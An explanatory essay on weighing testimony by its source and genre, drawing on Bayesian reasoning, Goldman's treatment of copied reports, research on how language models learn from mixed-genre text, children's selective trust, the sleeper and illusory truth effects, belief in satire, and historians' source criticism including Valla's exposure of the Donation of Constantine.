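# Teaching language models to weigh testimony by its source and genre

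## What does it mean to weigh testimony by its source and genre?

Testimony is any claim that reaches someone through another person, an institution or a text. Most of what people know about history, medicine or distant countries comes from testimony, as does nearly everything a large language model can state. A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue a passage one word at a time; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The text includes encyclopedias and scientific papers along with satire, fan fiction and advertising. Weighing testimony by its source and genre means using who made a claim, and what kind of text it appears in, to decide how much the claim should change one's mind.

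Suppose the claim that water from a certain mountain spring lowers blood pressure appears in four places. A newspaper reports it on the health page, a satirical website runs it in a story, a village priest in a novel swears to it, and the company that bottles the water prints it in a magazine advertisement. Even if the wording were identical in all four, a sensible reader would treat them differently.

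### Source, genre and intent

The newspaper should be judged by its source reliability, which is how often what it asserts as fact is true. No source is equally reliable on every subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of friends, who are very reliable about the music they like but often much less so about politics. A newspaper may likewise be careful about court cases but careless about nutrition.

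The question of reliability does not apply to the novel, because the novelist has not claimed that the spring does anything. Genre is the kind of text (news report, satire, novel, advertisement), and it tells a reader whether and how the author means the statements as fact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an influential definition by the philosopher C. A. J. Coady counts a statement as testimony only if the speaker offers it as evidence, is competent to make it truly, and addresses people who need evidence on an open question. The priest's oath is not testimony by that standard. Jennifer Lackey's account is looser and fits satire better. She separates speaker testimony, where the speaker reasonably intends to convey information, from hearer testimony, where the hearer reasonably takes the speaker to be conveying it. For someone who sees only a screenshot of the plumber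 story with the site's name cropped off, the story may be hearer testimony without being speaker testimony.

A text's genre doesn't determine how reliable each claim in it is. A historical novel may contain a carefully researched railway timetable, and an honest newspaper will quote liars.

The advertisement raises a different difficulty, because the bottler does mean the claim as fact and may know more about the water than any journalist, but also wants to sell it. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a paper on how a layperson can choose between rival authorities, cites figures on research into new cancer drugs, where 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. That gap could arise without anyone lying since, as Goldman notes, an interest can bias an opinion that its holder sincerely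 believes.

### One number for all of it

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, lets a reader put reliability, genre and intent on a single scale:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(source says it | true) / P(source says it | false)

The vertical bar means "given that", and the fraction is the likelihood ratio. It is the chance that this source would make this statement if the claim were true, divided by the chance that it would make it if the claim were false.

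Suppose a reader gives the spring water a 10 percent chance of working before seeing any report, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that the newspaper would print the story 45 percent of the time if it were true and 5 percent of the time if it were false. The newspaper is then 9 times as likely to print the story if it is true, so the odds after reading it are 9 to 9, or a 50 percent chance that the water works.

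A decent newspaper can have a likelihood ratio of only 9, because the ratio is a different quantity from reliability. If a newspaper with that ratio encountered equal numbers of true and false stories, it would print nine true ones for every false one, making it 90 percent reliable. But its report of a claim that had a 10 percent chance of being true raises that chance only to 50 percent, because false claims of that kind outnumber true ones nine to one.

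The satirical site would run its plumber story whether or not the water worked, so the ratio is close to 1 and the reader stays at 10 percent. The story doesn't count against the claim, as a habitual liar's assertion would, because the liar's ratio is below 1. Although the story isn't evidence about blood pressure, it may be decent evidence that people have been talking about the spring. The novel's ratio is also near 1. If the company would print the claim in its advertisement 90 percent of the time when it is true and 60 percent of the time when it is false, the ratio is 1.5, and the reader moves from 10 percent to about 14.

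### Why a copy adds nothing

Suppose a second newspaper carries the story. If its reporters investigated the story independently and the paper also has a likelihood ratio of 9, the odds go from even to 9 to 1, and the claim's probability rises from 50 to 90 percent. If the second paper reprinted the first one's article, the probability stays at 50 percent.

Goldman proves this. Write X for the first report and Y for the second. The combined ratio splits into two factors:

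P(X and Y | true) / P(X and Y | false) = [P(X | true) / P(X | false)] × [P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false)]

If Y blindly follows X, then Y is certain to appear once X has, whether or not the claim is true. The second factor is then 1 divided by 1, and the combined ratio is just the ratio for X alone. Goldman's result also holds when Y follows X only some of the time. If the second paper repeats 80 percent of the first one's stories, or 40 percent, the factor is still 1 as long as the rate is the same for true stories and false ones. The second paper adds support only if it is more likely to repeat a story when the story is true. If it would repeat 80 percent of the first paper's true stories but only 40 percent of the false ones, the factor is 2 and the claim's probability rises from 50 to 67 percent. The step to 90 percent assumed full conditional independence, which means that nothing connects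 the two reports except whether the claim is true or false.

Philosophers disagree about how much support a repeated claim adds. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, describes a cheat in a logic exam who peeks at three equally able classmates. One has written one answer, two have written the other, and the cheat saw one of those two copy from the other. The pair should then count for no more than the lone dissenter. Lackey objects that a copier does add some support if they check the answer first, or at least know that the neighbour is good at logic. That seems right, and Goldman's formula already allows for it, since a copier who checks is less likely to pass on a mistake. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that the formal proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra holds whenever the two probabilities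 in the second factor are equal. How often real repeaters meet that condition is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between a newswire client and a rival newsroom.

Sources can also lack independence without copying each other. In another of Barnett's cases, one person judges a chick's sex by its head movements and millions of others judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time. When the methods disagree about a bird, an onlooker should think each answer about equally likely, despite the millions on one side, because those millions are either all right or all wrong. The web is full of this kind of agreement, with thousands of pages relying on one press release.

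### How text reaches a language model

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) defines a language model as a conditional probability distribution over next tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might follow.

Developers produce such a model in stages. In pretraining, the first stage, the training program runs through trillions of tokens of text. At each position the model assigns its probabilities, and the program looks up the token that really came next and slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) to make that token more probable. Bachmann and Nagarajan, in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), stress that the model always continues from the real document in training but from its own earlier output in ordinary use. A false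 phrase it has just produced therefore becomes part of the text it must extend plausibly.

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts, such as example answers to users' questions. A common variant uses human ratings of the model's replies. This variant moves the model from continuing anybody's text towards answering in one voice. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting vs. Acting* that models trained this way became worse at predicting what comes next in arbitrary documents.

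In retrieval, a search program finds documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. This involves no training, so the model's weights don't change, and the documents have no effect on the next conversation unless someone supplies them again.

So a model can go wrong about the spring water in two ways. It can fail in the weights, when the satirical article was in its training data and months later it tells a user with high blood pressure to try the spring. A model has internalised a training document if it answers questions as though the document's content were true. The model can also fail in context, when a search returns the satirical page and the model repeats it as news.

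The two failures call for different remedies. In context, the site's name and the absurd headline may be in the prompt, and the model only has to use them. Training adjusts the weights to make certain words more likely after certain other words, and no step in that procedure stores a claim with the name of its source. Copies are a particular problem in training. By Goldman's arithmetic, the tenth reprint of an article should add no evidence, yet each reprint moves the weights further in the same direction. Developers remove duplicates from their corpora, but a rewritten version of the same press release can easily remain.

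Even a cleaned web corpus mixes many genres. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens by format, meaning a page's style, intent and venue. Personal blogs made up 22.9 percent, product pages 11.5 percent, news articles 9.0 percent, encyclopedia-style "knowledge articles" 3.6 percent, spam and advertisements 2.2 percent, and creative writing 1.9 percent. Satire is not among their 24 formats, so the plumber story would have to be classed as news, creative writing or something else.

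Removing less trustworthy genres from the training data can hurt a model's performance. *Register Always Matters* (2025) compared models trained on different kinds of web text. Opinion writing alone produced the fourth-best model, news did surprisingly badly, and adding opinion to a mixture of instructional and descriptive text improved the results markedly. These results come from standard benchmarks, which don't measure whom a model believes, but they give developers a reason to keep opinion writing in the training data.

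### What prediction rewards

Pretraining does push a model to recognise genre. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats each document as having a hidden context that changes which words are likely to follow. If genre is that hidden context, the best possible prediction is a weighted average:

P(next token | text) = sum over genres of P(genre | text) × P(next token | text, genre)

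After the words "the town's new head of medicine, a", a newspaper will probably continue with "cardiologist" and a satirical site with "plumber". A model that can identify the kind of text from the preceding paragraphs will predict the next word better, and training will reinforce whatever in the weights made that possible.

A model can learn to tell authors apart without learning which of them to believe, as Andreas showed with a toy encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed a set of propositions A, another third believed a different set B, and the rest believed everything in both, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 articles, with no labels to show who had written what. By the fifth token of an article, the network's internal state identified the type of author with 98 percent accuracy. Of the articles the network then generated, 31 percent fitted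 an A author, 33 percent a B author, and 36 percent only an author who believed both. Even if A were true and B were nonsense, nothing in the training would have indicated this or led the network to write more like A. Andreas makes the same point about ordinary text with a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". To predict the next words well, a model has to draw on the beliefs of someone who thinks rutabagas are sentient.

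Prediction may reward something closer to tracking truth. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that false statements cluster in the same documents. If they do, a model that notices one falsehood can predict the next claim better. The gain can be calculated in their simplified setting, where each document is either wholly true or filled with random answers. Knowing which kind it is saves one bit per prediction when half the documents are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99 percent are. Their evidence for clustering in real text is weaker. In a set of news articles, pairs of events labelled as certainly false appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance, but these labels mark events that an article says did not happen, rather than factual errors in the article.

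Even if the hypothesis holds, the model learns to match the accuracy of the surrounding text. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 8B a factual sentence to complete. The probability of the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. This is sound behaviour for predicting documents, since a page with two errors may well contain a third, but it is a fault for someone who wants to know the answer. In the simplified setting, "true" also means only the answer that appears most often in training.

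A language model can come to prefer a wrong answer that appears more often in its training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on mathematics problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions 59 percent of the probability, where copying the training frequencies would have given 50. When the errors all followed the same false rule, that advantage vanished, even in models of up to 3 billion parameters, although the correct solutions kept a slight advantage over one false rule of a different design. When the consistent false version made up 60 percent of the corpus, the models preferred it in 72 percent of comparisons, and at 80 percent of the corpus they preferred it in 90 percent. Krestnikov concludes that, in these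 settings, the training objective has no inherent "truth compass".

These were small models working on formal problems, and the text gave no sign of whether a solution came from a textbook or a crank. Real documents contain many such signs, but experiments are needed to show whether models learn from them which sources to believe. The prediction objective encourages a model to detect the signs, because a textbook and a crank continue their sentences differently, but it doesn't encourage the model to favor the textbook when a user asks a plain question.

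## How do people decide whom to believe?

People rely on testimony even though other people make mistakes and sometimes lie. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that humans have a set of mental abilities, which they call epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. If people only made honest mistakes, a listener might still do well to believe them blindly, since they are wrong no more often than the listener is and know things the listener doesn't. Lying is the bigger danger, because a listener benefits only from true information, while a speaker benefits from whatever has the desired effect, true or false.

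Vigilance towards the source means asking whether a speaker is competent and benevolent. Competent speakers have genuine information on the subject, and benevolent ones intend to share it with their audience. The company that bottles the spring water may be competent but not benevolent, and a kind neighbour who recommends it may be the reverse. Both qualities vary with the occasion. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, a good authority on Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Judging every case separately takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression, which they form very quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, which Sperber and colleagues cite, people judged strangers' trustworthiness from photographs. Judgements made after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with those made without a time limit, although that agreement doesn't show that either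 set was accurate.

Vigilance towards the content means checking a claim against what the listener already believes. Sperber and colleagues think this check takes little extra effort, because understanding a sentence already brings related beliefs to mind. If Lucy says that Gil is 22, a listener who thought Gil was a doctor will notice the clash, since medical training takes years. The listener must then trust Lucy less or stop believing that Gil is a doctor, depending on which belief is less secure.

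In Bayesian terms, the listener's existing beliefs set the prior odds, and the speaker's competence and benevolence set the likelihood ratio. But an implausible claim can also lower the listener's opinion of its source, as in Lucy's case.

### Children's trust in accurate informants

Much of the experimental work on vigilance concerns young children. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (2007), Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues showed 3- and 4-year-olds films in which two women named four familiar objects, such as a spoon or a ball, one more accurately than the other. The women then gave conflicting made-up names, such as "toma" and "gobi", to objects the children didn't know, and an experimenter asked the children which name was right. Each of the two experiments included about 20 to 30 children of each age. The table shows the percentage of answers in which they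 sided with the more accurate woman, where guessing would give 50.

| Accuracy of the two women | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67 | 88 |
| 100% and 25% | 68 | 80 |
| 75% and 0% (first experiment) | 50 | 80 |
| 75% and 0% (second experiment) | 55 | 69 |
| 75% and 25% | 51 | 62 |

The 3-year-olds did better than chance only when one of the women had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues infer that children of this age stop trusting anyone who makes a single error, which leaves them with no way to choose between two people who have each made one. The 4-year-olds favored a mostly accurate woman over a mostly inaccurate one, but only slightly. When the experimenter asked whom they would like to consult about a new object, they chose the woman who had been 75 percent accurate over the one who had been 25 percent accurate only 53 percent of the time.

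The 4-year-olds may have counted each woman's errors or estimated the proportion of her answers that were wrong. Every woman named four objects, so both methods lead to the same choice. Pasquini and colleagues suggest a way to tell the two methods apart. Suppose one informant is wrong four times out of eight and another is wrong four times out of four. A child who counts errors will trust them equally, but a child who tracks proportions will prefer the first. The difference matters outside the laboratory too, because a reader who counted errors would trust a small crank newsletter over a large newspaper, which prints more errors in a year.

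An informant's niceness can also affect whether young children believe them. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) pooled 88 experiments from 51 studies of children aged 3 to 6. When one informant was knowledgeable but unpleasant and the other was pleasant but less knowledgeable, 3-year-olds showed no preference for the knowledgeable one, while children aged 4 to 6 consistently preferred the knowledgeable one.

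### Judging motive

Children take longer to learn that a speaker may want to mislead them. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes an experiment by Couillard and Woodward in which children looked for a sticker under one of two bowls. An adult pointed to the empty bowl every time. The experimenter had called this adult "tricky", and the adult would keep the sticker if the child failed. The children were shown where the sticker was after each round, but after ten rounds the 3-year-olds still hadn't learned to choose the other bowl.

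Mascaro and Sperber (2009) found in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* that 3-year-olds prefer a kind informant to a mean one when they can choose between them. But when they hear only one speaker, they can't reliably conclude that the opposite of what that speaker says is true. Mascaro and Morin argue that children have most of the mental abilities this requires but expect people to be honest. That expectation is usually right. American adults report telling fewer than two lies a day, a tiny share of everything they say.

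Stengelin, Grueneisen and Tomasello (2018), in *Why should I trust you?*, tested whether older children would distrust someone purely because of what that person stood to gain. Children aged 5 and 7 had to find a ball in one of two boxes, and a puppet had seen which box held it. In the cooperative version, both players won a sticker if the child found the ball, and in the competitive version, the puppet won one only if the child failed. While the experimenter was out of the room, the puppet whispered a tip, which was always wrong.

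Almost every child followed the cooperative puppet's first tip. Only 6 of 23 five-year-olds and 11 of 24 seven-year-olds rejected the competitive puppet's first tip, so even at seven, more than half the children took advice from a rival who would gain if they lost. In the next round, after one bad tip, 22 of 24 seven-year-olds distrusted the competitive puppet, but 21 of 24 also distrusted the cooperative one, which had every reason to help them. Among the five-year-olds, 20 of 23 distrusted the competitive puppet and 13 of 24 distrusted the cooperative one. The children found it much easier to learn from a bad result than to work out in advance why a tip might be bad.

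Adults aren't good at recognising lies from a speaker's manner. Sperber and colleagues review research in which even trained people did poorly, including when the liars were three years old. A speaker's incentives are often easier to find out than their sincerity, so it may be better to check the incentives.

### Does trust have to be earned?

Philosophers have argued for centuries about what entitles a listener to believe a speaker. Gelfert (2018) points out in *Testimony* that most agree testimony can give knowledge, but they disagree about how and when it does.

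David Hume held that our confidence in witnesses has to rest on experience. He wrote in "Of Miracles" that it comes "from no other principle than our observation of the veracity of human testimony". Philosophers call the modern form of this view reductionism, because it reduces trust in testimony to other kinds of evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionism holds that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no standing reason to think the statement false.

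Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, held that trust needs no such support. Reid thought God had given people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what others say. Tyler Burge has defended a secular version, in which a hearer may accept any intelligible statement that someone presents as true unless there are stronger reasons not to.

C. A. J. Coady objected that Hume's argument fails on either reading of "our observation". If "our" refers to people in general, Hume knows about most of their observations only through reports, so the argument assumes the reliability it was supposed to justify. If it refers to one person, hardly anyone has checked enough reports to support the trust they place in maps, birth dates and medical advice. According to Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony*, Coady concludes that testimony is a basic source of knowledge, in many respects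 like perception and memory. Coady also argues that a shared language couldn't exist unless most statements in it were true, since nobody could learn what "rain" means from people who used the word at random.

Coady's objection is a good argument against requiring each person to verify testimony from scratch. It gives much less support for believing any particular stranger, because a language can remain usable even when a great many advertisements are false.

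Sperber and colleagues add a psychological objection to default trust. People who examine a claim only when something seems wrong must already have been watching for signs of trouble, and that watching is itself vigilance. They compare this to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians trust each other not to collide only because everyone pays some attention to where the others are going.

The children's behaviour fits a mixture of the two views. In the model that Pasquini and colleagues propose for 4-year-olds, children trust every informant at first and trust an informant less after each error. Reid would then be right about where trust begins and Hume about how it should change afterwards. The model describes children's behaviour without settling what would justify it, but it does show that the practical disagreement between Reid and Hume is about sources with no track record.

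### Are people gullible?

Psychologists have a related dispute about what people actually do. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues argued in the early 1990s that people automatically accept a statement as they understand it, and reject it only afterwards, with extra effort. In the experiment that Sperber and colleagues describe, participants read supposed translations from Hopi, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. The experimenters sometimes distracted them as they took in that word. As Gilbert predicted, distracted participants later remembered false statements as true.

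Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was, and learning that it isn't a star was of no use to them. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the experiment in 2005 with statements whose falsity would be informative, such as "Patrick is a good father", they did not find automatic acceptance.

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, has gone furthest in arguing that people resist persuasion. In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), he reviewed research on propaganda, political campaigns, advertising and religious missions, and concluded that they change far fewer minds than people suppose. On his account, people who accept a false claim usually do so because it fits what they already thought, not because they deferred too much to its source.

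Mercier's argument is stronger when people care about the answer and already hold an opinion. But much testimony concerns matters on which readers have no opinion and little at stake, like the health benefits of a spring they will never visit. Gilbert's results may describe that situation quite well, and the failures shown most clearly in experiments involve similar material.

### Forgetting the source and remembering the claim

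Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave students articles on current questions, such as whether an atomic submarine was feasible. Each article was attributed to a trusted source for some students, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and to a distrusted one for others, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately after reading, a net 23 percent of students had moved towards the article's position when the source was trusted, compared with about 7 percent when it was distrusted. Four weeks later the gap had gone, and both figures were roughly 12 to 14 percent.

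Over time, the trusted sources lost influence and the distrusted ones gained it. Psychologists call this delayed gain the sleeper effect. The usual explanation is that readers remember an argument longer than their reason for discounting it. Kelman and Hovland (1953) supported this in *"Reinstatement" of the Communicator in Delayed Measurement of Opinion Change*. When they reminded listeners after three weeks who had given a talk, the difference in influence between the trusted and distrusted speakers returned. The listeners still had the information about the source but weren't using it until they were reminded.

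Later researchers often failed to reproduce the sleeper effect. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues, 1988) reports that it occurred reliably when people learned that a source was untrustworthy after reading the message, but not when they learned it beforehand. The effect of a warning may therefore last longer if it appears at the top of an article rather than at the bottom.

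Repetition can make a claim more believable even without an argument. In *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate the truth of 60 plausible statements on a seven-point scale, in three sessions two weeks apart. Twenty of the statements appeared in every session. Their average rating rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while the ratings of the other statements stayed about the same. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. The students had received no new evidence between sessions, and in Goldman's terms each repetition was a pure copy, which should not have changed their opinion.

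Begg, Anas and Farinacci (1992), in *Dissociation of Processes in Belief*, tested how source memory and repetition together affect belief. They attributed statements to named speakers and told participants that one group of speakers was truthful and the other was not. Participants later rated the untruthful speakers' statements as less true than the truthful speakers', so they had made some use of the source, but still as truer than statements they had never seen. Begg and colleagues explain this by two separate processes: recollecting the source takes deliberate effort and often fails, whereas familiarity arises automatically and people mistake it for a sign of truth.

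Familiarity is generally a reasonable guide to what is true, since people probably hear "Paris is the capital of France" more often than any rival claim. It becomes a poor guide when a single source can easily repeat itself.

### Satire taken as fact

Someone can repeat a satirical story as news without mentioning its source. In *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, Poulsen, Bond and Garrett measured how many Americans believed such claims. Over six months in 2019, they asked a panel about 120 political falsehoods that were circulating widely on Facebook, 48 of them from satirical sites, and analysed the answers of 480 people. One claim was that the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had pretended not to speak English to avoid questions about her Green New Deal. Participants saw a plain statement of each claim, without the original headline or the name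 of the site.

On average, 7 percent of respondents rated a satirical claim "definitely true", compared with 9 percent for the other falsehoods. Not all of them were sincere, since some people will endorse anything that makes the other party look bad. In a separate survey, the researchers had tested false claims they invented themselves, which nobody could have read anywhere, and an average of 4 percent rated those "definitely true". Sincere and confident belief in the typical satirical claim may therefore be nearer 3 percent, though it reached about 16 percent for the most widely believed one.

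These figures don't show how often readers misread satire in front of them. Some participants may have heard a claim from a friend who took it literally, and others may have found the plain version plausible. Poulsen and colleagues acknowledge that removing the humour could have inflated belief.

In one survey, the more likes, shares and comments a story had received on Facebook, the more people believed it. This link was stronger for satire than for other falsehoods. People were generally more sceptical of satirical claims, but this difference disappeared at around 50,000 interactions. The pattern resembles the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim more believable, but it's unclear from the survey whether repetition increased belief or believable stories spread further.

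*Maybe you know that article is satire* (Nieman Lab, 2019), by the same three researchers, reported some evidence that people fall for satire that flatters their own side. At least 15 percent of Republicans were confident of 8 of the 23 claims from *The Babylon Bee*, a conservative satirical site, and almost one Democrat in eight was certain of a claim from *The Onion* about the White House adviser Kellyanne Conway. In the fuller analysis, however, people were better at rejecting satirical claims that helped their own party than neutral ones. Poulsen and colleagues suggest that people find jokes at the other side's expense funnier, and so dismiss them as jokes.

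Telling readers a text's genre seems to help them decide whether to believe it. Researchers writing in Nieman Lab describe their experiment comparing a label that identified a post as satire with a warning that fact-checkers had found it inaccurate. They call the satire label "uniquely effective", though the article gives no figures. Readers were less likely to believe or share a labelled story, and they thought its source less credible. One plausible reason is that readers who know a text is satire understand why it is false, so they don't have to wonder who is right, as they might after a fact-checker's warning.

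### Four abilities to test in a model

According to this research, a good judge of testimony needs four abilities, and the experiments suggest how to test a language model for each.

The model should track how accurate each source has been. A useful test would give both sources some errors, because a model that can only recognise a perfect record does no better than a 3-year-old. It would also vary how many claims each source makes, so that counting errors and estimating the error rate lead to different answers.

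A test of whether a model can judge motive must use a source that hasn't yet misled anyone, as with the puppet's first tip. Once the source has misled someone, the model could reject the advice on the source's record alone. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) already uses the idea of vigilance to study how AI systems respond to malicious advisers.

A model has the most trouble remembering a claim's source when it learned the claim in training, because it can no longer consult the document. An experimenter can ask about the claim alone, then again with a reminder of where it came from, as Kelman and Hovland did with people. If the answer changes only after the reminder, the model has kept the information about the source but doesn't use it unprompted.

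The last ability is discounting repetition, which language models and people both do poorly. A test of it needs independent reports as well as copies, because a model that ignored all repetition would pass a test with only copies.

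## How do historians test a source?

Historians can't question most of their witnesses, who are dead, so they use a method called source criticism to decide what to believe. The German historian Ernst Bernheim codified it in an 1889 manual, and Langlois and Seignobos (1898) turned it into a course for students in *Introduction to the Study of History*. They teach students to doubt every statement in a document until they have a specific reason to believe it. This is stricter than Hume's view, since even an author's good record isn't enough reason to believe their next statement. Langlois and Seignobos admit that such doubt is unnatural and compare it to swimming, because a person who falls into the water instinctively does what will drown them.

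In external criticism, historians ask who made the document, when and where, and whether the surviving text is the one the author wrote. In internal criticism, they ask what the author meant, what the author could have known, and what reasons the author had to distort it. Historians need both, because a genuine document can still contain lies. People can easily forget this when a document is called "authentic", which means only that its origin is certain.

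### Who made it, and when

A signature is weak evidence of who wrote a document, because forgers can sign it with any name. Vrain-Lucas sold the French mathematician Michel Chasles forged letters signed with the names of Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene.

Langlois and Seignobos compare a document with others of known origin. Handwriting can rule out an author. For example, Saint Bonaventura, born in 1221, can't have written a poem that survives in eleventh-century script. Vocabulary and official formulas can also indicate when and where a document was written. The events in the text narrow the date further. The author probably wrote after the latest event mentioned and before the next one they would have mentioned if they had known of it. Historians also look for traces of the document elsewhere. If nobody quoted a supposedly ancient charter before the seventeenth century, and the only scholar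 who had seen it was a convicted fraud, the charter is probably modern.

Primary sources come from the time under study or from people who took part in the events, while later writers compile secondary sources from other accounts. The label depends on what the historian is studying. An American school textbook from 1963 is a secondary source on the Revolution but a primary source on what schools taught then. Even a primary source is rarely first-hand throughout. A general who describes a battle is mostly repeating what officers reported, so a historian has to ask who saw each event.

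### Tracing copies to a common origin

Suppose twenty manuscripts survive of a work whose original is lost. In one passage, eighteen have the same wording and two have another. If seventeen of those eighteen were copied from the remaining one, all eighteen count as a single witness, even though a majority vote would favour them.

Langlois and Seignobos look for shared mistakes to tell which manuscripts are related. Two scribes may well copy the same correct word, but they are very unlikely to make the same slips in the same places. If two manuscripts share errors, one must therefore descend from the other, or both from a lost copy that contained those errors. Historians use these shared errors to draw a family tree of the manuscripts, then set aside every copy whose parent survives.

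The method also works on authors who retell a story. Three chroniclers who report an event are only one witness if two of them copied the third. The ninth-century writer Einhard took parts of his work from the Roman author Suetonius, so those parts are not evidence about the ninth century. Close agreement is therefore a warning sign of copying, because people who saw the same event notice different things. The most convincing accounts differ overall but agree on a few points. When Langlois and Seignobos can't tell whether two accounts are independent, they don't count the agreement. This is a little too strict, because by Goldman's arithmetic someone who repeats a report but sometimes checks it adds some support.

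### Meaning, knowledge and motive

Historians begin internal criticism by working out what the author meant, which may not be the literal sense. Langlois and Seignobos admit they have no sure way to detect a hoax, because its author deliberately leaves no sign of the joke. Their only general rule is to suspect another meaning when the literal one is absurd, obscure, or at odds with the author's known ideas. This rule would miss a satirical story with a plausible plot.

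Historians then examine each statement in the source separately. A bill of sale contains a date, a place, two names, an object and a price, and any one of these may be false while the others are true. For each statement, historians ask where the author was, how soon the author wrote it down, and whether one person could have observed what it describes. For example, nobody on a battlefield can count all the dead, so casualty figures are often guesses.

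They also go through a list of motives, including profit, party loyalty, vanity and the wish to tell a good story. A historian must judge these by what the author saw as an advantage. For example, Langlois and Seignobos think Charles IX of France was boasting falsely when he took responsibility for the St Bartholomew's Day massacre of Protestants in 1572, although his claim looks like a confession. They don't treat a sincere tone or vivid detail as evidence of honesty, since a practised liar can supply both.

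All these checks yield only probabilities. When a fact rests on one document, historians should write "Thucydides states" rather than assert the fact themselves. Even a large number of witnesses can't make a claim credible if it contradicts established science. Thousands of people have testified to seeing the devil, but historians reject his existence. They accept that the Athenian ruler Pisistratus existed, even though no account survives from a contemporary who saw him.

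### What each genre can prove

Historians use a chronicle, a saint's life and a tax roll from the same town to answer different questions. The chronicle is useful for the order of events, though the chronicler may have copied much of it and invented the speeches. The saint's life is poor evidence for miracles but good evidence of what its readers admired. The tax roll shows who lived in the town and what the authorities thought each household owed, though householders had good reason to hide property from the collector.

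Even fiction can be evidence. A poem about golden gates shows that the poet knew of gold and of gates, but not that anyone had gates made of gold. Langlois and Seignobos are harsher about legends. They argue that removing the miracles doesn't turn the rest into history, just as removing Puss in Boots from the fairy tale wouldn't make the Marquis of Carabas a real person.

The most reliable evidence is often something the author never meant to provide. A liar has to place the lie in a believable setting, with real customs and institutions, and has no reason to falsify those. In *The Historian's Craft*, the French historian Marc Bloch called people who leave such evidence witnesses in spite of themselves, and thought historians had come to trust them more and more. The bottler's advertisement for spring water is weak evidence about blood pressure, but quite good evidence that customers worried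 about it.

### The Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine, a famous forgery, shows how these tests work together. It is written as a decree in which the fourth-century emperor Constantine, newly baptised and cured of leprosy by Pope Sylvester, gives the popes an imperial palace, a crown, and control of Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Almost everyone accepted it from the ninth century to the fifteenth, and at least ten popes cited it, according to Christopher Coleman's introduction to *The Treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922).

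Valla, an Italian scholar, wrote the treatise in 1440 while working for a king who was campaigning against the pope over territory in Italy. This motive is a reason to check Valla's arguments, and readers could do so without trusting him.

One argument compares the decree with what happened afterwards. Coins continued to appear in Constantine's name, historians recorded no change of ruler, and power in the West passed to Constantine's family. This suggests that the transfer never took place, but it doesn't show that the document is a forgery, since an emperor might sign a grant and then ignore it.

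The decree's wording is evidence of its date. The writer lists "satraps" among Constantine's nobles, but that title was not used for high officials at Rome until the middle of the eighth century. The writer also makes the clergy "patricians and consuls", although Constantine's empire had only two consuls at a time. By the eighth century, "consul" had become just a mark of rank. The decree describes the emperor's diadem as pure gold with jewels, but the real one was cloth, so the writer was probably picturing a medieval crown.

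The decree also contradicts itself. Constantine places the pope above the bishop of Constantinople, but later announces a plan to build a city named after himself in the "province of Byzantia". That city is Constantinople, so it couldn't have had a bishop yet.

Not all of Valla's arguments hold up. In *The Donation of Constantine and the critique of Lorenzo Valla*, Roger Pearse (2001), a self-described non-scholar, goes through them one by one and finds the core sound. But he notes that "satraps" might be a corruption of the text, and that Valla relied on another forged document to argue that Constantine's gifts had gone to an earlier pope. A single copyist who modernised the vocabulary could also explain several of the odd words, so they aren't fully independent clues, though no copyist could have altered the coins.

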